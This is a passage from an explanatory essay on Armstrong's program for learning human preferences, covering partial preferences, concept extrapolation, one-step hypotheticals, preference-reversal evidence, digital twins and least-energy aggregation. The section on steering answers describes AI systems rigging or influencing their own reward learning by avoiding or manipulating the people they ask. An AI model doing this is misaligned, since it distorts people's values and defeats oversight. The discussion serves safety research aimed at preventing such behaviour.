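The same danger arises if the AI fixes the meaning first and then searches the brain for a variable that matches it. A superintelligence with access to everything a person senses could calculate the temperature far more accurately than the person's own feeling of heat does. The result would be a function of what is in the person's head, but the person never computes it. Armstrong would identify the internal variable another way, for example by finding which parts of the brain respond when somebody asks "are you feeling hot?", and only then check how well it tracks temperature.

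One commenter objected that an account that starts with variables has assumed the hard part. Children understand cups by using them before they know the word, and the commenter doubts that what lies beneath our words is made of anything like separate symbols. Armstrong's test doesn't need words, since any measurable pattern in the brain could in principle predict something. But the objection suggests that finding the right patterns may be much harder than checking them.

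### Extending a preference to unfamiliar cases

Partial preferences are mostly about familiar situations, but a utility function has to rank every possible world. The robot that sorts blue eggs from red cubes illustrates the problem. Its objects come from *Neural Categories*, in which the blue eggs typically also have fur, glow in the dark and contain vanadium, while the red cubes are smooth, do not glow and contain palladium. As long as these features occur together, it doesn't matter which of them the robot cares about.

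Then purple cubes appear. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong considers three ways to extend the robot's preferences:

- The robot ignores purple objects. This requires a sharp boundary somewhere between a slightly purple red cube and a slightly red purple cube.
- The robot treats a purple cube as partly a red cube, and scales the reward to match. If sorting a red cube correctly is worth 10, then sorting something that counts as half a red cube is worth 5.
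- The robot takes its job to be sorting by resemblance. The room has four bins, so it uses the two spare ones for purple cubes and purple eggs.

All of these agree with all the robot's earlier preferences. Armstrong says the choice between them will depend on how machine learning extends concepts, on defaults the designers pick, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

A purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, is harder to classify. Its colour is exactly between red and blue, and it is roundish like an egg but has flat faces and sharp edges like a cube. The robot classifies it using its web of connotations. Colour is the strongest connotation but doesn't help, and the next strongest is the sharpness of the edges, so the robot treats the object as closer to a red cube. Armstrong remarks that the robot may simply have sensitive fingers, and that another robot could see the same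 object as closer to a blue egg. Something has to settle what the robot wants, and it is reasonable for a summary of one individual's preferences to depend on how that individual thinks, though it is less comfortable for them to depend on an accident of the robot's construction.

People's concepts can break down in the same way. Someone who prefers "natural" food may not know whether the word applies to meat grown in a vat. Armstrong thinks this is because "natural" has no definite meaning outside a narrow set of environments, not because the person fails to understand it. He would look instead at the word's connotations, such as "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting". People who say "natural" often assume all of these, though none of them is its meaning, and they are easier to apply to new cases. Vat-grown meat might be healthy and non-polluting but not traditional. Similarly, someone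 who opposes artificial genetic modification might accept selective breeding that achieved the same result, depending on whether they object to the technique or are wary of optimising living things in general.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. The word "natural" is a good test of that criticism. Its web of connotations preserves some of the content that a bare ranking of foods would lose, but probably not all of it. If vat-grown meat were healthy and clean and had become traditional, some people would still refuse it as unnatural, and it is not clear whether they would be confused or the list of connotations had missed what they cared about.

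In the last part of the toy model, objects unlike any the robot knows arrive on the conveyor belt, some of them alive, some floating or changing shape, and the robot can press a button to stop them coming. If it cares only about what goes in the bins, the button is worth nothing, because it can ignore the strange objects. But in one version of the example, the robot also loses 4.44 when a red cube leaves the room on the belt, and 2 when a blue egg does. It could then lose 2.22 + 1 = 3.22 by ignoring a strange object that might count as half of each. If the robot gives possible losses more weight than possible gains, pressing the button could be worth up to 3.22.

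### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work focuses on concept extrapolation, which addresses this step. He uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features on which someone built a goal stop occurring together, as colour and shape did for the robot. In a 2022 interview for AXRP, he described some early experiments at Aligned AI.

The company published a benchmark of pictures of faces. In the original pictures, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". An AI that learns to tell these apart might be using the faces or the words, since either one sorts the pictures correctly. The AI is then shown smiling faces labelled "sad". It has to detect that the expressions and words no longer match, and produce several possible interpretations of the original reward.

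Another experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other. Two zeros count as "zero" and two ones count as "one". People see two features here, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could classify the pictures by any of hundreds of curves and strokes. Armstrong found that an AI can learn which of these distinctions matter from unlabelled pictures. If it sees many pictures with a zero above a one, the useful division is between top and bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, the useful division is between left and right. This makes the purple cube look more manageable, since an AI would not have to consider every way of extending a preference, only those based on features it had seen vary separately in the world. He also reported that fairly standard training methods were enough, which had not been obvious before.

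These are small tasks in which a person can easily see what the candidates should be. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether work on faces would reveal much about extending a concept like legal equality. Armstrong said it might, and that the question was more practical than theoretical. He and his colleagues had considered starting with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin is always at the far right during training. Agents learn to run right, and ignore the coin when somebody moves it. In 2022 Armstrong expected the methods for pictures to work on CoinRun too.

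Past cases give some reason for optimism about extrapolating concepts. "All men are created equal" did not originally cover votes for women, but Armstrong sees a fairly direct path from one to the other. Sometimes a concept develops in more than one way, as when the everyday sense of hot and cold led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the neuroscience of how heat feels. Armstrong says that no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail.

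Filan raised a harder case. If someone wants a high bank balance, we could extrapolate that they always will, or that they will want a low one as soon as the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Both extrapolations fit all the person's past preferences, and no compromise between them is possible because one is the reverse of the other. Armstrong replied that if the person really had the second preference, there should be some sign of it beforehand, such as a plan to cash out, and that without one the AI should ignore the possibility. This is sensible, but it relies on human judgement about which changes are relevant, as Armstrong agreed. The normative assumptions of the previous section are therefore needed here too, as assumptions about which differences between worlds can matter to a person.

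### Are there preferences in the head to find?

The agenda stated that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, did not see how this was "even close to being possible". He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He considers this a very hard philosophical problem, and suggested that we might first need to understand what people do when they do philosophy, so that an AI could do it too.

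Armstrong replied that the problem is one of symbol grounding, not generalisation, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. Reclassifying the problem does not make it much easier. Grounding by prediction works when someone can check the external variable independently, as with temperature, but nobody can do this for consciousness in an arbitrary physical system. Among people, consciousness goes together with speech, wakefulness and a living brain, but a machine might have one of these without the others. It would then be hard to classify, like the purple icosahedron, but with much more at stake. Dai's objection seems to apply mainly to values of this kind, since most partial preferences are about things that people can check.

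Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, doubts that an AI would describe people in the right terms. Human values appear only at a certain level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI that learns only by predicting people will tend to describe them at lower levels, such as cells, where nothing corresponds to wanting. To find preferences, it needs what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means explaining something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Steiner suspects that much of the difficulty of Armstrong's proposal is hidden in this step.

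Another commenter replied that human brains also encode the world differently from one another, yet visitors to a foreign country manage to learn what its inhabitants value. Steiner answered with the example of wanting to be healthy. Today, "healthy" and a detailed description of well-functioning organs describe much the same lives. With better technology, someone who wanted to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to keep those organs would refuse. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* supports Steiner's point with a philosophical argument that any full account of what people care about must depend on how they divide up the possibilities. An AI that translates a preference into its own categories may therefore change the preference.

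In November 2019 Armstrong restated his agenda in a way that largely accepts this. He wrote that an AI needs a human theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. He also wrote that designers would have to build it in deliberately, because people use it without being able to describe it explicitly.

Steiner also argued that U_H exists in the AI's model of the human and not in the human, because people are clusters of atoms that have preferences only under some description. On this view, once designers have chosen how to model people, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed about U_H, but preferred to say that people have no consistent preferences and that the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

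This leaves open whether the partial preferences themselves are in the head. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, moved closer to Steiner's view. He imagines someone who feels fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer who mistakes the combination for a single feeling, "cold", can still use it to predict the temperature well, so the symbol counts as well grounded even though the person has no such feeling. But Armstrong had turned to mental models because behaviour fits too many explanations, and if observers can be wrong about someone's mind and still predict well, mental models may have the same problem. He answers that people share a theory of mind and a language, so their interpretations of one another tend to agree in ordinary situations. An AI would need to share enough of both to interpret people the same way.

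Gordon Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, raises a more radical doubt, that preferences are the wrong thing to look for. Worley describes them as statistical regularities in what people do, which come after decisions and do not cause them. Worley would instead study what goes into a decision, and guesses that this is valence, the positive or negative quality of an experience. The brain might produce valence by trying to minimise errors in its predictions. Finding out what people value would then be a problem for neuroscience.

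This is a stronger objection to revealed preference than to Armstrong's view, because his partial preferences are thoughts that people can have before they act. Worley acknowledged that people can observe their own preferences and be influenced by them. Steiner accepted that the brain plausibly uses something like valence to rate its options, but denied that this is what we mean by values. Steiner pointed out that a "decision process" also appears only at a chosen level of description. Worley conceded that the claim that preferences come after decisions may have been too strong.

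Philosophers have since raised similar doubts about both candidates. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that they increasingly question whether preferences are concrete manifestations of values. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026) describes widespread disagreement about whether valence lies in the content of a mental state, in an attitude towards that content, or in the role the state plays in the rest of the mind. Until this is settled, it is hard to say what a brain scan should measure to detect valence.

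*Valence & Normativity* describes valence as a number that one part of the brain assigns to a thought, although to the thinker it seems to be a property of whatever the thought is about. If that is right, it fits Armstrong's account fairly well, because a thought is much closer to a partial model than to a whole world. A scanner that could read the number might then help measure the weight of a partial preference, but it would not reveal what the thought was about, so the AI would still have to ground the symbols.

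## How can preferences at one moment be found without changing them?

Partial preferences exist in a person's mental models, but hardly any of those models are in use at any one moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong uses himself as an example. While he writes, he is thinking about how to explain his ideas, not about his moral views, his safety, his politics or his taste in music. He has preferences about all of these, since he could answer questions about them straight away. But a utility function built only from what was in his mind at that moment would include little except a wish to write clearly.

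An AI could learn more by asking questions, but a question may cause someone to form a new opinion, which may affect their later answers. Armstrong's solution is to define a person's preferences by how they would respond to questions, most of which nobody asks.

### One-step hypotheticals

Armstrong considers short events that would make a person use a mental model and pass judgement within it. A friend might ask a question, an email might arrive, or a television in the background might show something striking. The person need not say anything, because only the thought matters. If h is one of these events, M is the model it would bring to mind and J is the judgement the person would make, then the AI needs to know the map

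f(h) = (M, J)

for every h that could happen at or around t.

Suppose a remark makes someone imagine and compare two situations involving their friends. In both, X is sleeping with Y, but A knows this in one and wrongly believes that Y is sleeping with Z in the other. Someone who values honesty would think it better if A knew. J assigns a number to the pair of situations. Its sign shows which one the person prefers and its size shows how strongly, so swapping the two situations changes only the sign.

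Each event also has to be the first in its period. Armstrong suggests the period could last a week or so, since people are not always in a state to reflect. If the AI has a thousand questions, f gives the answer the person would give to each one if they had heard none of the others. A real person can hear only one question first, so nobody can collect all these answers, and the AI has to estimate them from whatever else it knows.

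An American survey from 1950 shows how much the order of questions can affect people's answers. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% of people agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When other people were asked in the reverse order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% then supported the communist ones. If the two groups were alike, reversing the order would have changed at least 37% of people's answers about communist journalists.

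Under Armstrong's rule, only the 36% and the 90% count. The rule stops an AI from getting the answer it wants by asking something else beforehand, but it also discards second thoughts. People who had just claimed a freedom for their own side's journalists may have realised that fairness required the same for the other side's. The AI could partly make up for this by also asking a single question that mentions both groups of journalists.

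Some of the hypotheticals raise issues that the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls these "one-step" questions and more usual ones "zero-step". He compares one-step questions with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He takes only the first step in that direction, by asking what the person, as they are now, would think if they met a new problem.

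### What is a violin worth?

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone, at various times and in various words, how much they would pay for a small violin. The prices vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5. An AI could use the mean, but the answers also contain patterns. The prices differ between morning, around midday and evening, and they change when the violin is accurately described as "handmade".

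These patterns suggest other ways of summarising the answers. The AI could give each evening answer more weight because there are fewer of them. Suppose that ten morning answers average 4, ten midday answers average 6 and five evening answers average 7.5. The mean of all 25 is 5.5, but weighting the three parts of the day equally raises it to about 5.8. The AI could also decide that one part of the day represents the person best, or that their liking for handmade things is only a passing reaction. Armstrong thinks that the person's meta-preferences should strongly influence these choices. Since few people have a view on whether their morning self or their evening self is the real one, the procedure would often have to use a default.

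In practice, Armstrong says, the AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and made further answers unreliable. It would then have to rely on what it knew about how this person values other things. If they generally pay more in the evening and react to certain words, a single price for the violin, together with the time and wording of the question, could give a reasonable estimate of what they would pay at other times and with other wordings. This assumes that people don't have separate quirks for every object.

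A commenter questioned whether the later answers are the tainted ones, since we usually think opinions become more valid with further thought. That seems true for many questions, including the one about journalists. But Armstrong prefers first reactions mainly because they give the AI less power to change the person's values. This makes them safer to use, though they may still be worse evidence of what the person wants.

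### Extreme situations and conditional preferences

Armstrong gives lower weight to judgements a person would make only in an extreme situation. Even a brief event can be frightening, for example, and someone in a panic might agree to almost anything.

Armstrong's advice to avoid situations in which our moral categories break down applies here too. He means moral distance, so in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* he counts ancient China as further from us than *Star Wars*. One example, from *models of preferences in distant situations*, is copying people into computers by a process that loses a lot of information, so that the copies seem similar to the originals but not identical. Armstrong would rather the AI avoid this situation than work out whether human preferences still apply there.

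Other preferences depend on circumstances. One commenter pointed out that a person might prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow, which seems to break the rule that swapping two situations only reverses the sign of J. Armstrong replied that this is a conditional preference. The person might, for example, want whichever fruit they had not just eaten, and that preference stays the same from day to day.

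The preference "if I hear a good argument, I want to believe it" can be treated in the same way. The person already has it at t, so it belongs in the function. A belief they would form on hearing some future argument does not belong there until they have heard that argument. Otherwise, an AI could add almost any belief to the function by finding a persuasive enough argument for it. The AI still has to work out what the person counts as a good argument, as opposed to one that merely persuades them.

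### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

Many psychologists think that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Some of the evidence comes from preference reversals, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first demonstrated with gambles more than half a century ago. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* gives the example of a 28/36 chance of winning $10 and a 3/36 chance of winning $100, which are worth about $7.78 and $8.33 on average. When people choose between the two, most take the likelier $10, but when they price each gamble, most price the chance of $100 higher.

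The effect is large and reliable. According to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, reversals can occur more than half the time with specially designed gambles. They also occur when people weigh a smaller sum soon against a larger sum later. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, people chose the sooner sum 74% of the time but bid more for it only 31% of the time. When the sums were losses, the difference was in the opposite direction, at 25% for choices and 62% for bids.

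The way a question is framed can also change people's answers. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) repeated a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman with 2,058 Americans. People who read about a decision in terms of losses were keener on the risky option than those who read about it in terms of gains. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, calculate from these data that the two groups' average ratings were 0.76 standard deviations apart.

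Armstrong expected the hypotheticals to reveal many contradictions, so none of this refutes him. "Which would you take?" and "What would you sell it for?" are different events, so f can contain a different judgement for each. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, from 2025, gives a similar account of earlier research, in which different ways of asking prompt different strategies of judgement. Most people who reverse also do so in the same direction, which would not happen if they made up their answers from nothing. It seems more likely that they build their answers from fairly stable parts, such as a liking for safe bets and an attraction to large prizes, and that the question affects how much each part counts.

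However, the result then depends on how many questions of each kind the AI includes. If it considers mostly choices, it will conclude that the person prefers the likely $10, and if it considers mostly prices, it will conclude the opposite. The definition of f does not settle the mix, and no fact about the person obviously does either, so the procedure needs another normative assumption here.

Choice blindness raises a different problem. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it, in which people looked at pairs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen picture and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected picture instead. People failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some gave reasons that fitted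 only the face they had rejected.

If people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, an AI cannot assume that their explanations describe the mental model behind their choices. It has to identify the model the person was using when they made the judgement. Choice blindness also shows how easily a machine could alter what someone likes. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people can come to like a rejected option more within seconds of it being presented as their choice. Other researchers have reported shifts in political and moral attitudes. An assistant that misreported a person's earlier answers might therefore change their later ones, which is a good reason to estimate answers instead of collecting them in long conversations.

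People may be less blind to the swaps than the 87% suggests. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025, presents evidence from behaviour and pupil size that people can detect swaps covertly. If so, some of the original preference survives even when a person goes along with the wrong picture.

A reader called Avturchin asked Armstrong whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they then stick to in order to stay consistent. Avturchin could imagine giving a random answer about the rights of Neanderthals and later finding reasons why it had to be true.

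Armstrong replied that it was "a bit of both". He expects answers to new questions to contradict one another more than answers to familiar ones do, but not to be completely random, and he thinks that how the wording affects the answers is itself informative. He considers the later rationalising irrelevant because the AI doesn't actually ask the person all these questions, so they have no answer to defend.

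This deals with the rationalising, but only partly with the randomness. If someone could easily go either way on the Neanderthals, f will contain about as many judgements on one side as on the other, and they will roughly cancel out, which is a fair description of a person with no opinion. But a small change in the mixture of questions could make the total favour one side, and the AI might act on that result in a matter of great importance. Armstrong's advice to avoid ambiguous situations would help, as long as the AI can tell weak reactions that cancel out from settled indifference.

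### Why an AI might steer the answers

An AI whose only goal was to learn f would have no reason to prefer one answer to another. If it was also trying to satisfy the preferences it learned, it would have a reason to favour answers that were easier to satisfy.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example. An AI thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. Suppose it can predict that the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give half weight to each aim, cause three deaths, and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have sought the answer, and might have given something up to get it.

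Such an AI could steer people in many ways, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or asking leading questions. In the trolley problem, people tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of the train. An AI that had to generalise from simple cases could ask about whichever version supported the conclusion it was steering towards.

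Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two ways in which learning can be open to this kind of interference:

- Learning is **riggable** if the learner's actions can change which reward function it will learn on average.
- Learning is **influenceable** if the result can depend on what the learner does, and not only on facts about the world that its actions leave alone.

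Their example is a child deciding between two careers. The child will ask one parent and adopt whichever career that parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor.

| What the parents would say | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this | Yes | Yes |
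| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other would say | No | Yes |
| The parents would agree, and are equally likely to say either | No | No |

If the child knows what each parent will say, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. If the parents' answers are independent, each career has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot make either career more likely. But the choice of parent still determines the career whenever the parents disagree. The career is settled before the child asks, and asking merely reveals it, only if the parents always agree.

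Riggable learning can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from becoming a doctor. But asking the father would have scored higher by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

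Learning that is influenceable but not riggable can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI will play white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. White still has a 50% chance of being the side the AI is rewarded for, so the learning is not riggable. But the AI makes the switch, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

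Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the two parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary agent learned to avoid them and go straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate of the reward, which still gave banking half the weight, but −0.1 by the reward it would have learned from either parent.

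The remedy is to tie the reward to something the agent cannot affect. An AI that must maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. Tampering with the envelope gains it nothing if it must instead maximise what that person would have written had they never switched it on. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by fixing a default course of action and using the reward that the agent would have learned by following it. On the grid, the default was to ask the mother. An agent that used the reward it would have learned by asking her went to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

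A one-step hypothetical describes what someone would have thought at time t if they had first been asked a certain question. An AI cannot go back and change this, so it has no reason to manipulate the person after t. This protection requires t to come before the AI has had much influence on the person.

Protecting the learning process from the AI also requires designers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", which brings back the problem of symbol grounding. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting the process therefore also makes it harder for people to correct a mistake in it.

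### How well can an AI predict one person's answers?

Since nobody can observe most of f, the approach depends on how well an AI can predict what a particular person would think. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a large language model a great deal of information about someone and have it answer new questions as that person would. A model used this way is often called a digital twin.

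Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, then answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Toubia and colleagues asked participants 500 questions over several weeks and used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, to predict answers withheld from it.

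| | Park and colleagues | Toubia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 59.3% (always giving the commonest answer) | 59.2% (guessing at random) |
| Language model with personal information | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| The same people asked again | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Share of the gap between baseline and retest closed | 67% | 56% |

The last row is more informative than the ratio that such studies often report. By that ratio, the models were 92% and 88% as accurate as the people themselves, but the baselines, which use no information about the individual, would score about 75% and 72%. The two columns are not directly comparable, because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right.

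Predictions are less impressive when the questions are new. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited Toubia and colleagues' participants back for 19 further studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented. The twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for a model given only demographic facts such as age, income and political party. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

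Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from personal information, which raised accuracy by 12 points over demographic facts alone. Their newer model may explain part of the difference. Their questions may also have been closer to what participants had already talked about. They removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but participants had still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and given some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

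Personal information did not help the model predict people's choices in games played for real money. With all of this information, its predictions were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The participants were consistent in these games, with a correlation of 0.90 between their two sets of choices, so they seem to have had stable dispositions that the interviews and surveys did not capture.

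The models also tend to be more rational than the people they represent. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that prevents a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of people refused it, but only 4% of their twins did. An AI that relied on the twins would mispredict many of these people's answers. It would also fail to consider whether the people who refused had made a mistake or had a real preference against causing harm by their own action.

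Estimating f requires knowing how each person responds to different wordings, and the evidence here is particularly weak. Wang and colleagues found that the twins reproduced the overall framing effect, with a gap of 0.94 standard deviations between wordings, compared with 0.76 for people. But among people who had read the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003. Across 12 such experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The twins could predict the average effect of a change in wording, but almost nothing about which people would give unusually high or low answers. The predictions came from GPT-4.1-mini, so current models may do better.

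The comparison with people's own consistency is also less demanding than it looks. Toubia and colleagues repeated each experiment with the same version the person had seen before, so 81.7% measures how stable an answer is when the wording stays the same and does not show how the person would have answered the other version. By then, the participants had also worked through many other questions, so they were not hearing each one first. A correct prediction also does not show which mental model the person was using or how strongly they felt.

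*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the preferences a language model gives depend on how the question is worded and on which model answers it. An AI that used a language model to estimate f would therefore have to separate the effect of a question's wording on the person from its effect on the model.

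## How are conflicting preferences combined into one function?

If an AI has good estimates of how a person would answer each hypothetical question, it has a large collection of weighted partial preferences, many of which conflict. It still has to give every outcome a single number. Armstrong first tried adding the preferences together, then switched to another method in September 2019.

### Adding them up

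To add preferences, the AI first turns each one into a small utility function. If someone prefers A to B, then A gets 1/2, B gets −1/2, and every other outcome gets 0 because the preference doesn't involve it. The AI multiplies these numbers by the preference's weight, then adds up the results from all the preferences for each outcome. The assistant that bought bacon added scores in a similar way. That worked because both preferences gave a score to every way of living, whereas most partial preferences compare only a few outcomes.

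In *Toy model piece 5* (2019), Armstrong gives an example of the problem. A person has five preferences, all of weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. A wins two comparisons and loses none, so its total is 1. B wins three and loses one, so its total is also 1, even though the person prefers A to B. If the person also prefers B to a sixth outcome, F, B's total rises to 1.5, above A's. B scores higher only because the AI has compared it with more bad options.

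The AI could also ask the person to compare A with D and E, which would raise A's total. But Armstrong points out that the person may have no separate view about A and D, and may just combine "A over B" with "B over D" when asked. The totals would then depend on how many of these derived comparisons the AI happened to ask for.

Adding preferences together also counts implied preferences twice. "A over B" and "B over C" together put A one point above C. Including "A over C" doubles the gap to two points, even though the first two preferences already implied it. Armstrong thinks the extra preference should, if anything, sometimes shrink the gap, since its weight of 1 indicates the person doesn't prefer A to C very strongly.

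Adding preferences also requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. *Toy model piece 2* considers a scale on which each preference has an average score of 0 and a top score of 1. Suppose there are 100 worlds. A preference that favours one world over the other 99 gives it 1 and the others −1/99. A preference that opposes one world gives it −99 and the others 1. If both preferences concern the same world, its total is 1 − 99 = −98, so the opposing preference easily outweighs the favouring one. Armstrong finds this acceptable, because opposing a world rules out only that world, while favouring a world rules out the other 99. This is a reasonable argument for the scale, but it isn't based on what the person thinks about the worlds.

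### Fitting the gaps

Armstrong's replacement treats a weight as a distance. If someone prefers H to G with weight w, then H should score w more than G. Where neither outcome appears in any other preference, the AI can make the gap exactly w. Where preferences conflict, no function can get every gap right, so the AI chooses the one that misses by the least overall. For a utility function U, Armstrong calls the total miss its energy:

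E(U) = Σ w × (w − (U(H) − U(G)))²,

where the sum runs over all the preferences. The weight appears twice, as the gap to aim for and as the importance of getting it right. Some partial preferences rank many outcomes, as "the more people smile, the better" does. For these, Armstrong averages the squared misses, so that a preference does not count for more just because it covers more pairs.

Only differences in utility matter, so in the five-outcome example we can set U(B) = 0. Writing a, c, d and e for the utilities of the other outcomes, the energy is

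(1 − a)² + (1 + c)² + (1 − a + c)² + (1 + d)² + (1 + e)².

D and E each appear in only one preference, so d = e = −1 makes their misses zero. To find a and c, we set the derivative with respect to each of them to zero:

- −2(1 − a) − 2(1 − a + c) = 0, which gives 2a − c = 2.
- 2(1 + c) + 2(1 − a + c) = 0, which gives a − 2c = 2.

The solution is a = 2/3 and c = −2/3. The table compares this with the result of adding, shifted so that B is again 0.

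| Outcome | Adding | Least energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −2/3 |
| D and E | −1.5 | −1 |

A now has a higher utility than B. If the person also prefers B to F, F gets a utility of −1 and the other utilities stay the same. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 implied by comparing each with B and the 1 implied by comparing them directly.

The two methods also rank C and D differently, though the person never compared them. Adding ranks C below D because C lost twice. The least-energy function ranks C above D because the person prefers A to C by only 1, which raises C's utility. The person's judgements don't really support either order, so an AI should treat its ranking of C and D as a guess.

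Armstrong calls two outcomes linked if a chain of preferences joins them, whichever way each preference points. All five outcomes above are linked through B. Within a linked set, exactly one function has the least energy once we fix the utility of one outcome.

To prove this, note first that the energy is a quadratic that never falls below zero, so it has a minimum. Suppose that two functions U and V both reach the minimum and agree about B. Let M be the function halfway between them. On each preference, M misses by the average of the amounts by which U and V miss. For any two different numbers x and y, the square of their average is less than the average of their squares:

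((x + y)/2)² = (x² + y²)/2 − ((x − y)/2)².

If U and V missed any preference by different amounts, M would therefore have less energy than the minimum, which is impossible. So U and V give the same gap for every preference. Since they assign the same value to B, they also assign the same value to every outcome one step from B, then to every outcome two steps away, and so on through the whole linked set.

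### The sorting robot

In *Full toy model*, Armstrong applied this formula to the robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot hears each question in many wordings and answers with varying strength, so each preference has an average weight. For a red cube, the robot prefers the right bin to the wrong bin with weight 20, the right bin to the floor with weight 12, and the floor to the wrong bin with weight 12. Its preferences for blue eggs are weaker, with weights of 17, 9 and 9 in the same order.

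These judgements conflict slightly. Going from the wrong bin to the floor and then to the right bin should be worth 12 + 12 = 24, but the robot values the direct move at 20. Let the floor be worth 0. The weights are the same on either side of the floor, and there is only one solution, so the right bin must be worth some amount x and the wrong bin −x. For red cubes, the energy and its derivative are

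E(x) = 20(20 − 2x)² + 24(12 − x)²

E′(x) = −80(20 − 2x) − 48(12 − x) = 208x − 2176.

The derivative is zero at x = 2176/208, or about 10.46. For blue eggs,

E(x) = 17(17 − 2x)² + 18(9 − x)²

E′(x) = −68(17 − 2x) − 36(9 − x) = 172x − 1480,

which is zero at about 8.60. The robot's function therefore gives 10.46 for a cube in the right bin and −10.46 for one in the wrong bin, and 8.60 and −8.60 for eggs.

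For cubes, the direct comparison implies a value of 10 and the comparisons with the floor imply 12. The direct comparison effectively has 77% of the influence, partly because it has more weight and partly because changing x by 1 changes its gap by 2. The result is therefore much closer to 10.

Adding would have given 16 for cubes and 13 for eggs, more than any of the robot's judgements imply. This would hardly affect how the robot traded cubes against eggs, because the ratio is 1.23 by adding and 1.22 by the new method. But it would affect how the robot traded cubes against something that appeared in only one preference, because adding would inflate the value of the cubes and not of the other item.

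Armstrong also gave the robot tiny preferences, of weight 0.001, between different spots on the floor. He assumed that machine learning would discard these as noise, so even this simple example relies on a step before the formula is applied. He wrote that working through the example made him think there might be a cleaner way to combine preferences.

### Outcomes that nobody has compared

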